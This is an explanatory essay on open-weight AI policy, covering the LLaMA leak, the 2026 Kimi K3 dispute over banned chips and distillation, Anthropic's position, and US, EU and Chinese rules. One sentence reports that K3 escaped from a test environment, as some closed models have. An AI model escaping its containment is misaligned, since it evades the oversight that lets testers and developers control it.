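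Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and, to prevent misuse, gave the weights to academic researchers and others case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which users' computers share directly with one another, so no single website can take it down. By the middle of March, a programmer had written software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Nobody could have rebuilt the model that quickly, because training it took far more computing power than an individual can afford.

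Seger and colleagues call this leak predictable. Meta had to trust every recipient with a file that anyone could copy, and only one of them had to post it for it to leak. If Meta had hosted the model and let researchers query it, they would have had no file to leak, but they could not have studied the model's inner workings as freely. OpenAI took that approach with GPT-3, whose weights have never become public. One example does not prove that hosting is safe, but the comparison suggests that Meta's mistake was to distribute the weights and rely on recipients to protect them.

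Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June 2023 to warn that the leak of its LLaMA model could lead to fraud, harassment and malware. Investigators have not publicly traced a major attack to the leaked copies, although such a link would be hard to establish. In July, Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have persuaded Meta that it could accept open release, or the company may already have planned the change.

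### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars Chinese companies from buying. He said Moonshot had also used more of these chips in Thailand, probably for training, and had distilled American models on a large scale, switching its means of access to avoid detection. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

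Some of the doubts about the distillation charge came from a competitor. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. OpenAI would benefit if people believed that Moonshot had reached the frontier by copying, so Ball's doubt carries more weight than Moonshot's own denial would.

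According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the US government considered three responses. It could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict the company's access to American technology. It could impose sanctions, which the Treasury Secretary said were "on the table". The president could also make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. None of these would retrieve K3 once Moonshot had published it, but they could cut the company off from chips and customers. They also responded more to an accusation of theft than to fear of misuse. Uren cites a single anonymous source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

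On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised it. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

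Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Sharma reports that the company's income from paid access to its own service has since tripled, so the free weights did not stop people from paying. MacCarthy notes that K3 escaped from a test environment, as some closed models have, but did not break into anyone else's systems. In early September the administration was still considering its options.

### What Amodei and the signatories disagree about

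Anthropic did not sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others accused the company of using safety as a cover for its business interests. Amodei replied on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out, in a statement that Anthropic published.

| Subject | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
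|---|---|---|
| A ban on open weights | Against | Against |
| Benefits of open weights | More access, competition and control for customers | Largely agrees, and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good |
| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying | Also wants targeted measures, and a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Effect on safety | Outsiders find flaws and defenders get comparable tools | Attackers may gain at least as much, especially in biology |
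| Tests before release | Support testing, but do not ask for it to be compulsory | Compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Chips | More computing power for startups and researchers | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China |

The two sides agree on more than the accusations suggest. Amodei thinks a ban would not affect the criminals it targets, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. His main worry is that an authoritarian government could have better AI than America, a danger he thinks does not depend on whether that government's models are open. His second concern is misuse, where he thinks open weights may be riskier.

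The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests to establish the danger before release. Waiting for harm is often tolerable with a hosted service, because the host can then fix the model. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, which is a strong reason to test first when a model might help someone cause a pandemic. It is a much weaker reason to delay a small model that summarises emails, and Amodei would not test such models.

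Compulsory tests also bring back part of the ban that both sides reject. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy, who also opposes banning open models as a class, says tests are ineffective unless the government can ban the models that fail them. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), a critic accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. The accusation would be fair if most useful models failed the tests but not if only a few dangerous ones did, so the dispute depends largely on the threshold for failure, which Amodei has not set.

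Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that K3 undercuts. These interests explain why each company argues so forcefully, but they don't show which one is right about biology.

### American policy

In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, recommended that the government collect evidence about open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of the report, points out that a country that bans open weights must also stop its citizens from accessing models published elsewhere.

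In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of some closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the controls did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule in May. Congress has mostly acted through rules on what the government buys and uses. In December 2025, for example, it gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

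The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos then prompted the president to sign an executive order on 2 June 2026. Sen's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the order's main section, under which security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the partners who get the model first. The scheme is formally voluntary, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it licensing in practice. It had already shaped how OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

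Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot be sure which models the framework covers, because the government has not published it. MacCarthy reports that it apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of the campaign Nvidia helped lead. If so, Meta would face a review before offering a capable model as a hosted service, but not before publishing the weights of the next version. This is the wrong way round, because the hosted model is the only one Meta could still fix after release.

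Congress could change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, describes three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which matters most for open weights. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would be hard to arrange at companies based in China.

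### The European exemption and its limits

Many laws do not yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) names the EU's AI Act as an exception. Under the Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and companies that build on their models. They must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

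The exemption has two important limits. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, so K3 would probably not qualify, because Moonshot makes large hosting businesses negotiate a separate agreement. The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is six times the weights used per token times the number of training tokens:

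- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the limit.
- Kimi K2: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴, less than a third of it.

K2 is the newer and more capable model, but it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. A limit based on computation can therefore cover an older model and exclude a better one that its developer trained efficiently. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit, but only after somebody notices it.

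A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because published weights are hard to monitor, the code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but such an order does not affect copies that people already have.

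### China's two aims

At a conference in Shanghai the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping called for more open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks that some observers read too much into this line when they took it as a promise of continued open-weight releases, because Xi's next point was about security and control. Chinese policy regularly demands both openness and control, and Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them.

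Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, so officials must have thought the risks acceptable. The models bring considerable benefits because they attract customers to Chinese cloud companies and compete with expensive American services. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead officials to reconsider, because running the best models takes millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would need to organise. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open-weight models began to threaten Chinese computer systems.

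On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It therefore would not end open releases, but it would let officials refuse individual ones.

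The American directive of June did almost the opposite, cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's hosted models while published weights stayed outside American controls. China's approach is better suited to the technology if the aim is to prevent irreversible releases, but the American one makes more sense for denying a rival the use of the strongest models.

### Whom a ban would stop

In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends largely on whom the ban binds. MacCarthy argues that the government could enforce a ban against the sites and cloud companies through which most people get these models, and that driving a model underground would deter ordinary users. He compares such a ban to gun laws, which reduce harm even though some criminals keep their guns.

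The LLaMA torrent is a good reason to doubt that a ban on hosting would stop determined people, who could get the file without Hugging Face and run a small model without a cloud company. But even a heavily compressed copy of K3 needs at least 18 H100 chips, so an attacker without that hardware would have to rent it, perhaps abroad. A ban would therefore hinder misuse most with the largest models, while depriving law-abiding hospitals and startups of models of every size.

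Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful in the United States. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. That ruling may not extend to model weights, because nobody can read them the way programmers read source code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from a group that campaigns for new technology, argues that the amendment limits the government's power over open models. Even if weights count as speech, courts allow some regulation of speech. As a foreign company acting abroad, Moonshot has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications.

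*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that the legal status of weights is unclear but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. When officials license speech, US courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and prompt judicial review. The voluntary framework would do badly by this measure because the government has kept its rules secret, so a developer cannot check a refusal against them.

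### Export controls

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The June directive could take effect immediately because Anthropic still held the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, the company had to switch both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. A similar rule for an open-weight model would force the developer to check the identity of everyone who downloads it. An article in Just Security warns that this would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

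Controls on chips act earlier, before a model exists. They did not prevent K3. Moonshot either got round them, as Kratsios claims, or built a model close to the frontier without the banned chips. The controls may still have slowed K3 down, since Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers for lack of computing power, which suggests that they had some effect. Amodei argues for better enforcement. But chip controls delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, including models that a Malaysian hospital might want.

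### Tests and tiers

Tests before release can make that distinction if someone has the time to run them and the power to act on the results. The British and American institutes ran some tests on K3 in the 11 days before its weights came out, but neither could have delayed the release. Testers would also need to attack the weights as a criminal would, and 30 days of access is little use if the developer shares only the version that refuses harmful requests.

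MacCarthy proposes to make compliance a condition of access to the US market for both American and foreign models. That would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, because American companies are valuable customers. A developer that publishes its weights anonymously or has no interest in American business would have less reason to do so. Amodei accepts that effective tests would have to be global, and hopes China will see that preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons is in its own interest. The American and Chinese governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September.

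Özcan and colleagues propose tying each tier of openness to demonstrated safety. A developer would publish a powerful model's weights only with credible evidence that the developer or others could manage the risks, and would otherwise offer narrower access. This is the most promising of the instruments because it lets most models through and delays only the few that might do irreversible harm. It would also have given Meta an option in 2023 between handing out the model files and refusing researchers altogether.

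Safety is hard to demonstrate because a skilled person can remove a model's safeguards, so a developer cannot prove a model safe by showing that it refuses harmful requests. The developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society has defences against it, for example because software companies have had time to fix the flaws the model can find. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore ask for better preparation across society as well as better safeguards. A model could then move to a more open tier as defences improve, much as GPT-2 did, but a workable scheme needs an outside judge, whereas OpenAI judged its own evidence.

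A tiered approach to release also needs most leading developers to take part. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If only American companies followed the tiers, the rest of the world would download Chinese models instead.

### Countries that rely on other people's models

Many governments would rather not depend on a single American company, and the suspension of Fable 5 showed them the risk. They see open weights as the most practical way to avoid this dependence, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank. CNAS recommends that American companies compete by offering services that keep running in a crisis, because it thinks sovereignty depends more on continuity than on where the servers are. After June, customers may want that promise in a contract. According to an August article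 in Just Security, suppressing American open-weight models would probably not slow China down, but would send these countries to Chinese models.

Sharma compares the position to that of countries that bought telephone networks from Huawei on cheap Chinese credit. A downloaded model restricts its user less than a network switch does, since the user can copy it, run it anywhere and keep it for good. But the "sovereign AI" that Malaysia announced in 2025 was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

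Sharma thinks the dependency is still shallow because a ministry can retrain its system on another country's model within months. It deepens as engineers, software and adapted versions accumulate around one family of models. South-East Asian projects have built on both American and Chinese models to avoid this, and Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that other countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign systems with modified open models of their own. If China's final rules stop Moonshot from publishing K3's successor, a ministry that relies on K3 will need another developer's model, and few American companies currently publish one as good.
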